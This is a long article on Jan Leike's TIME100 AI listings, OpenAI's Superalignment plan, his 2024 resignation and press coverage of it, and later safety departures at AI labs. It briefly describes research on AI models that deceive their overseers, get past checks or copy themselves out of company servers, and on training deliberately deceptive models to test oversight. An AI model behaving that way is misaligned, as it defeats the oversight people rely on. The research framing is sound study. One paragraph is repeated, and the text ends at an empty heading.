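# Jan Leike in TIME's lists of influential people in AI and in the press, 2023 to 2026

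## 2023: the Superalignment team and the first TIME listing

Jan Leike is a machine learning researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as the people responsible for it intend, including on tasks they cannot easily check. From July 2023 he co-led the Superalignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He resigned in May 2024, publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture, and joined a competitor, Anthropic. TIME magazine named him in 2023 and 2024 to the TIME100 AI, its yearly list of the 100 people it considers most influential in artificial intelligence. The list first appeared in September 2023.

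Before turning to alignment, Leike worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. He took his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter. ML Anthology's publication list, *Leike, Jan*, includes papers with Hutter on idealised learning agents and, from 2017, the much more practical *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, written with Paul Christiano, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and two others. He spent about four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where, according to his website, he "prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF). RLHF replaces a hand-written reward with human judgement. People rate or compare a system's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the system then trains to score well with the reward model.

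In early 2021 Leike moved to OpenAI, where he became head of alignment. *Jan Leike*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, credits him with contributing to InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4. OpenAI used RLHF on all three. In 2023 Leike argued that RLHF, which he had helped to build, would not be enough for much smarter systems.

### The announcement of July 2023

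On 5 July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, set out their plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*. OpenAI used "Superalignment" as the name for both the problem of aligning AI much smarter than humans and the new team the two men would lead. They argued that RLHF depends on people being able to judge what a system does, and that people will not reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. The method would therefore stop working at about the point where failure becomes most dangerous. They thought such a system could arrive within the decade, and wrote that it might lead to human extinction.

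They gave themselves four years to solve the "core technical challenges", which put the deadline in mid-2027. A footnote added that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

OpenAI planned to use automated alignment research, in which AI systems do part or all of the research on aligning later AI systems. It would build a "roughly human-level" automated researcher, then scale it up with a great deal of compute, the chips and running time needed to train and study AI models. To trust this researcher, the team would need a training method that still worked on tasks people struggle to judge. The team would also search the trained model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and train some models to be misaligned on purpose to test whether its checks caught them.

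The promise that drew most attention was OpenAI's pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. "To date" limited the pledge to a share of what the company had secured by July 2023. If its total compute then grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so the wording did not promise all of it to Leike's team. Leike hesitated over this in an interview later that month, saying that the compute was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

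OpenAI had pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, but not all journalists kept that qualification. The Decoder, a trade publication, accurately wrote of 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI would dedicate a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips not yet bought. TIME's *Jan Leike* (2024) described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's "total computing resources", a much bigger promise for a fast-growing company. The article also reported that the team had ended and that Leike had complained about its struggle to get compute.

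### Why Leike wanted to automate his own job

Leike gave the fullest account of his reasoning three weeks after the launch, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Daniel Filan, who had written a theoretical paper with Leike in 2016, took him through the plan step by step.

In another interview that summer, Leike said that working out how to align a superintelligence might be beyond any human now alive, and that the easier question was how to align "GPT-N+1", the next model in line. He proposed that people instead align that model well enough to trust its research, so that it could help align its successor, and so on. He told Filan that he did not know what the final solution would look like and didn't think anyone did. He hoped for formal verification, or for a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but he expected the early automated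 researchers to work on the nearer problem of aligning the next version of themselves.

Leike pictured automation arriving task by task, rather than an AI replacing a member of staff all at once. He expected the wider industry to automate ordinary machine learning engineering anyway, such as writing an experiment, running it and reading the results. He saw it as his team's job to automate the tasks particular to alignment, such as choosing which experiment would improve oversight or deciding what to do after a paper is finished. The gains become large only when nearly all of the work is automated. If people still do one task in a hundred, the same staff can do about a hundred times as much research, provided the AI keeps up with its share. If they do one in a thousand, they can do about a thousand times as much.

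All of this depends on telling good alignment research from bad, and Leike relied on a principle he considered basic, that evaluation is easier than generation. Recognizing a good idea in a paper is hard, but much easier than having the idea and doing the experiments. The principle underlies scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people, often with AI assistance, judge AI work too complex to judge unaided.

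His example was computer code. In plain RLHF, a person judges whether a program is good, but people are bad at spotting bugs. Researchers can train a second model to write critiques. If a critique identifies the faulty line, the person only has to confirm the fault, which is far easier than finding it. With the critic's help, the person can supervise work they could not supervise alone. A system trained under that supervision can then become the assistant for a harder task, and repeating this process is called recursive reward modelling.

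Leike also had a way to measure whether the critic was helping. Researchers take a good answer and make a second copy with a subtle flaw. They show one of the two at random to a person with AI assistance and count how often the person finds the flaw. Separately, they train the same model as a "discriminator", only to tell the flawed version from the original, and compare its accuracy with how often the model's written critiques mention the flaw. The difference is the discriminator-critique gap. If, for example, the discriminator is right 90% of the time and the critiques name the flaw 60% of the time, the model contains information about many flaws that never reaches the person relying on it. Leike called a small gap "somewhat reassuring", since one copy of the model could catch a bug that another copy had planted in some code.

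Leike did not want to rely on training alone, because a model that had only learned to look aligned would pass any test it had trained on. Some checks therefore had to be kept out of training. One candidate was interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, though Leike thought it neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the problem. Another was generalisation from easy problems that people can supervise to problems too hard for them to supervise. The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out of the work on generalisation in December 2023.

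### Filan's doubts

An AI able to do alignment research would have to be creative, good at planning and well informed about how AI systems deceive people. Filan pointed out that this combination sounds dangerous in itself, and asked what would be left to solve if OpenAI could make such a system safe.

Leike called this an empirical question about the order in which skills appear as models grow. He said people can measure how well a model can lie consistently or copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how useful it is for research. He also denied that the AI researcher needs long-term goals. It can do small, self-contained jobs, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and people can join the jobs together. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment already requires keeping the larger aim in mind. Leike answered that people can put the aim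 in the prompt while training the system only on whether each suggestion looks good to them. This may well produce a weaker researcher than training on final results would. He accepted that because an internal research tool, unlike a chatbot, does not have to compete with other products.

I think the answer works better for the small jobs than for the whole research programme. Combining thousands of those jobs into a programme takes judgement about what matters, and if people keep making those judgements, they remain the bottleneck that 99.9% automation was supposed to remove.

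Filan's other main worry concerned the principle about evaluation. RLHF rewards answers that seem right to people, so a critic trained on human approval might learn to write critiques that merely sound convincing. People would then use those critiques to train the next critic, which would repeat the error. Leike agreed that this was a "really important, valid concern" and one of the main things his field had to find out. He proposed testing for it by deliberately training a model to deceive, giving it a harmless aim such as running a meaningless line of code, and seeing how much help it needs to get past the checks. When Filan pressed him on whether planted flaws give real ground truth, Leike withdrew the term but kept the weaker claim that there are ways to become very confident that one version is worse than another.

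They also discussed how automating research would help people make AI more capable as well as safer. Leike replied that the alignment community is much smaller, so alignment would gain more if both benefited equally. That holds if each side gets the same amount of extra labour. If automation instead multiplies each side's output by the same factor, their relative output stays the same, and who gets the compute becomes decisive. Leike considered a fast takeoff, in which AI improves dramatically within a short time, "reasonably likely", and thought only automated researchers could keep up with one.

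The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, praised the commitment of resources and the team's willingness to change course, but was "deeply, deeply skeptical of the alignment plan" and could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. Leike had no finished results to offer such critics. His team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not smart enough to be much help. He hoped to know within two years which techniques would work, and to have the automated researcher mostly done within three. He told Filan that if the team missed its goal, "we have to tell the public".

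### How TIME chose its list

TIME published its first TIME100 AI list on 7 September 2023, two months after Superalignment launched. Jacobs (2023), the magazine's editor in chief, wrote in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* that editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources. They gathered hundreds of nominations, cut them down to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone they chose. TIME (2023) added in its press release that industry leaders were among those it had asked.

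Jacobs described no scoring system, so a place on the list reflects the judgement of well-connected journalists and the people they consulted. He disclosed that TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, and that Salesforce, the software company Marc Benioff runs, had also invested in AI companies. The head of Salesforce's AI business was on the list. These ties are a reason for some caution about the corporate names, though they have no obvious bearing on Leike's inclusion.

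According to the full list in the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, TIME sorted its choices into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers. It put Leike among the thinkers as "Superalignment Co-Lead, OpenAI". He was one of five people from OpenAI on the list, along with Sutskever, chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and head of global affairs Anna Makanju. The thinkers also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI who were by then warning about it, and Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who criticized the industry on quite different grounds.

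Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who ran the project, told Jacobs that TIME wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who were grappling with ethical questions, and innovators working on social problems. Leike fits none of these descriptions well, because he worried about AI from inside one of the companies building it. He had held the job title printed beside his name for only two months, but his influence began earlier. Four of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences (Leike, Christiano, Legg and Amodei) were on the list.

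### Sutskever's partner, or the man with the plan?

TIME listed Leike and Sutskever separately, but it and other general news outlets gave Sutskever more prominence. TIME's press release advertised an in-depth profile or interview with Sutskever and did not mention Leike. The South China Morning Post illustrated its report on the new team with a photograph of Sutskever. Fortune (2023) profiled Sutskever on 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and referred to Leike as the "colleague" with whom Sutskever had written the July announcement.

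This is understandable, since Sutskever was a co-founder and far better known, but it gives a slightly misleading picture of the work. Leike is the announcement's first-listed author, and MATS credits him with developing OpenAI's approach to alignment research. Specialists who wanted to know how the plan would work asked him. He also received some recognition of his own in the general press. According to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, Vox named him to its 2023 Future Perfect 50, a list of people working on the world's biggest problems.

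The two kinds of coverage also differed in tone. Fortune highlighted the announcement's warning that superintelligence could disempower humanity. Leike had signed the whole announcement, including its claim that a concerted effort could solve the problem, and in conversation he was mostly hopeful. He told Filan that alignment looked "very tractable" and that his optimism had grown a good deal over the previous two years.

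Leike worried about a more ordinary problem than extinction. "We don't actually really know how aligned they are", he said of AI systems, and he described how that might play out. A company has a model that is probably safe, but a few experts are still uneasy, and releasing it would earn something like a billion dollars a week. The company waits a week, then another, while the experts' tests remain inconclusive and the pressure to release keeps growing. In July 2023 Leike's remedy was technical, to get much better at measuring alignment.

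## May 2024: the resignation and how it was reported

Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after Superalignment launched. In a series of posts on X, he gave reasons that had more to do with how the company was run than with any technical obstacle. Most journalists built their reports around one sentence from those posts.

### The week of 13 May

On Monday 13 May OpenAI demonstrated its latest model, GPT-4o. On Tuesday Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 but later said publicly that he regretted it, and Altman had returned within days. Fortune (2024) reported that in his farewell Sutskever endorsed Altman, Brockman, chief technology officer Mira Murati and his own successor, Jakub Pachocki. He said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is about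 as capable as people in all areas.

Leike followed on Wednesday with a post that read "I resigned" and gave no explanation, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. His last day was Thursday, according to AP News' *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat'* (2024). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, later wrote that Leike announced his resignation on Friday, which was actually the day he explained it.

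The news that OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team broke on Friday 17 May, the same day as Leike's thread. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* credited Wired with the news, while Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, credited Bloomberg. Altman replied to Leike's thread that day. On Saturday, Brockman posted a longer answer signed by himself and Altman, which a developers' forum reprinted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*.

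OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining staff, about 25 people by Kahn's count, to other parts of the company. Computing's *OpenAI prioritising 'shiny products' over safety, says departing researcher* reported that the company described this as part of a continuing restructuring. Research on long-term risks would continue under John Schulman, a co-founder who also led the team that fine-tunes models after their initial training.

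Not everyone took the change as a bad sign. Holmes noted in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, a newsletter from the technology publication The Information, that OpenAI preferred to place these researchers in its wider research arm rather than keep them "cloistered". Alignment researchers who work alongside the people building a model may well have more influence on it, but they also lose their own budget and leader. Holmes accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

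### What Leike wrote

Leike said he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world "to do this research", meaning research on aligning very capable AI. (AP News paraphrased this as "AI research", which is much broader.) He said he had been disagreeing with the leadership about "the company's core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. There is little reason to doubt that they disagreed, since Leike was a party to the disagreement and Altman did not deny it. But Leike named no decision or meeting, so outsiders could not judge who had been right.

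He then argued that OpenAI should devote "much more of our bandwidth" to preparing for the next generations of models. He listed subjects that he thought needed more attention, including security, monitoring, adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to trick it), alignment, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society. He was concerned that "we aren't on a trajectory to get there". An outsider with access could count the people and chips assigned to each subject, but would have to judge whether they were enough for models that did not yet exist. Much of the list lay outside his own team's work, so he seems to have been asking for more than a bigger budget. The Decoder lost some of this by reporting that he wanted more "computing bandwidth", because in ordinary office usage "bandwidth" also covers people's time and attention.

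He then argued that OpenAI should spend "much more of our bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models. The subjects he considered neglected included security, monitoring, adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to trick it), alignment, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society. He was concerned that "we aren't on a trajectory to get there". An outsider with access could count the people and chips assigned to each subject, but whether they were enough is a judgement about models that did not yet exist. Much of the list lay outside his own team's work, so he seems to have been asking for more than a bigger budget. The Decoder reported that he wanted more "computing bandwidth", which narrowed his meaning, because "bandwidth" in ordinary office usage also covers people's time and attention.

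Leike then called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and wrote that OpenAI carried an enormous responsibility for all of humanity. The famous sentence followed: "But over the past years, safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to ..." Safety culture means the habits, incentives and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in practice, regardless of its written rules. The claim about processes is easier to check, because a company either completes a required safety test before a release or doesn't. Leike had worked at OpenAI for more than three years, but he gave no example of a missed test, so readers had to rely on his standing and access. He also wrote that the decline had happened over "years", so he was not blaming it all on the boardroom fight six months earlier.

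He ended by urging OpenAI to become "a safety-first AGI company". He told the remaining staff to "learn to feel the AGI", which roughly means to take seriously that such systems are coming. He said he believed they could deliver the necessary cultural change and that he was counting on them. Though he had left, he still wrote "we" and "our", and he did not ask his former colleagues to resign.

### The line that made the headlines

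CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* and the other reports below all put "shiny products" in their headlines, but they differed on what had received less priority than the products.

| Outlet | Headline | Opening sentence or summary |
|---|---|---|
| AP News | "safety" | "safety" in the opening, "product safety" in the summary above it |
| CBS News | "safety" | "product safety" in the page description |
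| Fortune (Goldman and Kahn) | "AI safety" | "safety culture and processes" |
| The Verge | "safety" | "safety culture and processes" |
| Computing | "safety" | "safety culture and processes" |

Shortening the phrase to "safety" is reasonable in a headline, and three of the five outlets gave the full phrase immediately in the text. The verbs also matter a little. Leike described a slide over several years, but in Goldman and Kahn's headline the company "prioritized" products over safety, which sounds more like a decision. The Verge's "claiming" is slightly more doubtful than AP's "says".

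The larger omission was Leike's complaint about compute, which neither AP's early story nor Goldman and Kahn's mentioned, although it was the easiest of his claims to check. The Verge, Computing and The Decoder all reported it. AP's omission matters most because other outlets reprint its stories, so many readers saw Leike's judgement about OpenAI's priorities without the one specific grievance behind it. AP disclosed that it had a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI.

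Commentators sometimes went further than Leike had. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggested that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously and added that Leike "has said as much". He had written that the company was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious" about AGI, which doesn't imply that it had ever been serious enough. Lawfare also dropped the word "sometimes" when it shortened his remark about compute. In *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, published in The Information, Palazzolo wrote that Leike had complained that Superalignment had too little "say over the company's work". That may be a fair guess at what the disagreement was about, but Leike had asked for different priorities, not more authority for his team.

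### How "product safety" changed the claim

In one copy of the AP story, the summary reads that "product safety" had taken a back seat, but the opening sentence directly below it has only "safety". CBS News used "product safety" in the description that search engines and social media display, and "safety" in the headline. Editor & Publisher used "safety". Most likely, someone at AP corrected an early draft and the old wording survived in the summaries. The quotation marks begin only at "taken", so none of the outlets quoted Leike as saying "product safety".

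Product safety is about whether a product harms the people who use it. For ChatGPT, that would include giving dangerous medical advice or helping someone write malware. You would test it by measuring how often the product fails, how badly, and whether the failures are getting rarer. To test a safety culture, you would look at who in the company can delay a launch, what happens to an employee who objects, and whether the company postpones a release when a test is inconclusive the day before.

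A company can do well on the first and badly on the second. In Leike's 2023 example, a few uneasy experts hold up a lucrative release. Nobody has been hurt at that point, and perhaps nobody will be. The weakness is in how the company decides, and it becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable. Leike was writing mostly about those later models.

The altered wording also makes the charge easier for OpenAI to answer. The next day, Altman and Brockman pointed to the company's work on releasing GPT-4 safely. That is a good reply to someone who thinks the current product is unsafe, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks the company's priorities are wrong. The Milwaukee Independent moved further from the original wording by reprinting the AP story under a title about "public safety", a term that usually brings to mind police and fire services.

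### Did the team get its compute?

Four days after the thread, Kahn published the most detailed report on the compute complaint. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had an ordinary allocation in the company's budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

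Five sources said the team's compute shortage grew worse after November 2023. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of compute, and he played no part in directing the team after Altman's return. That timing fits Leike's phrase "past few months". Another source said the shortages had existed from the beginning. Both accounts can be true if the team was always short of compute and the shortage grew worse once Sutskever was no longer arguing for it. The team published its weak-to-strong paper in December 2023, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

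Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then is less clear. The pledge covered four years, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years with most of it in the fourth. By May 2024 the team would have been due about 4% of the July 2023 total at 5% a year, or less than 2% if most of the compute was to come in the fourth year. A share well under 20% after ten months is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of a broken promise. OpenAI also had not promised all of the compute to Leike's team.

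The refusals are better evidence, because a company planning to provide most of the compute later could still have granted some of the extra requests in the first year, especially from a team with a four-year deadline. A person on the team had similarly told TechCrunch that requests for a fraction of the promised compute were often denied, according to a passage reproduced by OODA Loop, a technology news site. That person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports are not necessarily independent. None of the sources gave figures. Still, Leike's complaint is well supported, since several people described the same procedure and named the same executive, and OpenAI offered no competing account. The headline claim that OpenAI "never delivered" is true of what the team received in its ten months, but less certain for the full four-year pledge.

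Journalists soon attributed that verdict to Leike himself. In May, The Decoder itself inferred that the promise was "apparently" not kept. In August, its article *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Leike had claimed the company broke its commitment, but the thread contains no such claim.

### Why so few people spoke openly

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. On the day of Leike's thread, Kelsey Piper of Vox explained why people who had already left might be afraid too. Piper wrote that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their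 vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars.

Altman answered on Saturday that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reported this and his statement that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quoted him as admitting that he should have known and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embrassed" running the company. OpenAI dropped the terms that month.

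The clause could have kept former employees quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it, so Altman's assurance about the past does not settle how much it mattered. Other former employees' silence is therefore little evidence of whether they agreed with Leike. Friendly farewell messages from that period, including Sutskever's, are also weak evidence of their writers' views, though nothing shows that the clause shaped his. Leike's criticism stood out partly because so few people with his knowledge had been willing to criticize OpenAI under their own names.

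### What OpenAI answered

In his first reply, Altman wrote that he was "super appreciative" of Leike's contributions to OpenAI's "alignment research and safety culture" and very sad to see him go. He added, "He's right we have a lot more to do," and promised a longer post. Altman acknowledged that work remained but did not admit that anything had gone wrong, and he thanked Leike for contributing to the safety culture that Leike thought had lost out. Computing printed a reworded version of the reply in quotation marks, with "determined" in place of Altman's "committed".

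In the longer reply, Brockman and Altman wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities and had called early for international governance. They said it had also laid foundations for releasing systems safely, citing GPT-4 as an example. They expected the future to be harder than the past, and said OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing severe risks from new models, for that reason. They listed scalable oversight, Leike's field, among the hard problems still to solve. They wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

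That last remark came closest to answering the charge about shiny products, since a company that delays a release for safety is putting safety first. But Altman and Brockman did not specify a safety standard or name a release. They also did not mention the compute shortage, the 20% pledge or the end of the Superalignment team. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* called the statement "a bit long-winded and vague". A timeline on a rationalist forum, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, was harsher, saying "It doesn't really say anything."

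Kahn and Neowin both read it as a change of strategy, from theorising about future models to testing models as the company builds them. This reading has some support in the emphasis on "empirical understanding", but it poorly describes what divided OpenAI from Leike. His team ran experiments on existing models, and he had told Filan that the central doubts about his plan were empirical questions.

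At the end of May, OpenAI announced a new safety committee. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as a new team with "the same charge" as the one Altman had dismantled. That is misleading because board members, including Altman, led the committee, and a group of directors can oversee safety decisions but does not replace 25 people running alignment experiments.

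### The pledge in August

In July, Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" and, if not, what the actual percentage was (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They also asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and set a deadline of 13 August for his reply.

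Altman addressed the pledge in a post on X on 1 August. "As we said last july," he wrote, OpenAI would devote "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work "across the entire company". Engadget reproduced the post in *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

Altman's version differed from what OpenAI had said in July 2023. It left out the four-year term and the cut-off date for the compute, and it covered all safety work instead of superalignment alone. Leaving out the cut-off date made it more generous, because a fifth of a growing total is more compute than a fifth of the 2023 total, but spreading that compute across all safety work could easily cancel the gain.

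Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 300 a year later. The original pledge would give 20 units to superalignment, while the new one would give at least 60 to safety as a whole. If testing products, filtering harmful content and watching for abuse already took 55 of those, OpenAI could meet the new target while leaving 5 for the problem Leike's team had worked on. Altman gave no figures for either total or for the share of compute then going to safety.

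At least one reader objected, in a note written for Altman's post under X's system of reader corrections, that the original commitment was to the superalignment effort and not to safety across the company (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note Rating*, 2024). News outlets were less careful. The Decoder wrote that Altman had "reaffirmed" the pledge, and Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported that OpenAI would allocate "up to 20%", although Altman had given 20% as a minimum. TIME quoted the August wording in its September profile of Leike, directly after his complaint about compute, without telling readers that the promise had changed.

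## From September 2024 to 2026: the second TIME listing and later resignations

Leike joined Anthropic at the end of May 2024, about two weeks after his last day at OpenAI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies. Fortune (2024) reported the move in a newsletter that also covered former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's complaint that Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT. Fortune suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping its rivals recruit.

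### TIME's second entry

TIME put Leike on its list again on 5 September 2024, with an entry by the reporter Harry Booth. Booth wrote that Leike cared about how humanity got through the arrival of superintelligent AI, and did not present his move to Anthropic as a win for the company: "For Leike, it's not about which company wins."

The entry is about 300 words long. It opens with OpenAI, and slightly under a third of it covers Leike's resignation, his complaint about compute and Altman's replies. His research gets about as much space. Booth took his material on the resignation from public posts and quoted his own interview with Leike only on research. Readers learned nothing new about what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and the entry did not cover whether Anthropic's safety culture was any better.

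Leike told TIME that "we made a lot of good progress in the last year", particularly in scalable oversight. He expected smaller, trusted models to do more and more of the work of aligning larger ones. "You always feel like you're in a race against time," he said, but he was optimistic that people could solve the problem. He had spent about eight of the previous twelve months at OpenAI, so he evidently did not think the research had failed, even though he had complained about the company's priorities.

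TIME again classed him as a thinker. In 2023 it had listed him by his job title, but in 2024 Booth introduced him mainly through something he had done in public. It was unusual to be listed twice, as 91 of the people on the second list were newcomers. TIME (2024) said its editors had consulted members of the first list to find new names.

Booth's entry disclosed that TIME had a licensing and technology agreement giving OpenAI access to its archives, and that Salesforce, run by TIME's co-chair and owner Marc Benioff, had invested in Anthropic. TIME thus had financial ties to both the company Leike had criticised and the one he had joined, which could have biased the entry in either direction. Booth included both the criticism and Altman's answers. The entry raised no difficult questions about Anthropic, but a short profile in a list of influential people would probably have left them out anyway.

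TIME has since published *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* and, on 27 August 2026, *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026*. In December 2025, Leike's MATS profile still mentioned only the 2023 and 2024 lists. This suggests he was not on the 2025 list, although such profiles often go out of date. Whether he is on the 2026 list is unconfirmed.

### Later departures from OpenAI

Reporters were already linking Leike's resignation to later departures from OpenAI. Ten days before Booth's entry appeared, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. The figure came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April and who said that only about 16 of some 30 people remained. Schulman, who had taken over research on long-term risks when Leike left, was among those who had gone. He held that role for less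 than three months before he too joined Anthropic.

Goldman named eight people who had left after Leike and Sutskever, but quoted none of the eight. She did quote Leike's line about "shiny products", which in effect served as their reason for leaving. Kokotajlo suspected that many of them shared his own worries, but could not speak for them all. He also said some of the researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

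In April 2025, Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, also cited Leike when it reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as OpenAI's head of Preparedness, the team that dealt with catastrophic risks from new models. The newsletter quoted Leike's sentence on "safety culture and processes" in full and added Fortune's finding that his team never received its promised compute. Unlike Leike, Candela stayed at OpenAI, cheerfully described himself as an "intern" on a healthcare team, and made no public complaint. OpenAI said it had consolidated safety governance under a single internal committee. Candela's move is some evidence of high turnover among the people responsible for safety, but it doesn't show that he agreed with Leike.

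The next head of safety to leave was Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems for two years. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that Heidecke was leaving after the company merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, a new vice president for both. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety staff under a research leader. That count does not include the end of Leike's team, which came 26 months earlier.

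David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, came much closer to repeating Leike's charge. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quoted his view that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson wanted layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

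In the same week, according to Constantin, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Altman and Brockman had said in May 2024 that they would accept such delays. The decision counts against the idea that products always came first at OpenAI, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint about how carefully the company worked before that point.

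### Sharma and Coxon leave Anthropic

The first widely reported safety resignation of 2026 was at Anthropic, Leike's new employer. Mrinank Sharma, a researcher on its safeguards team, quit in February, warning that "the world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quoted his complaint about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Leike had written something similar about OpenAI, and neither man specified which decisions he meant.

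Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he had helped make models more capable rather than safer. He announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Reports give dates from 7 to 9 September for the post. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself.

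Coxon distinguished between the two companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon had not called either company's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate under that much pressure and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He was leaving the industry altogether.

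In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his equity there vested. He still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He is therefore a good witness to what people inside both companies believe, but a much weaker one to misconduct at Anthropic, which he did not allege. Fortune's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), an Associated Press report, blurred the distinction between the two companies with a headline about what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", though he spent most of those years at OpenAI.

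Axios contrasted Coxon with earlier researchers who had resigned over safety "presumably after their stock vested". The contrast is fair for Anthropic's shares, but in May 2024 a former OpenAI employee could lose even vested equity by criticising the company.

### Comparing Leike's audience with Coxon's

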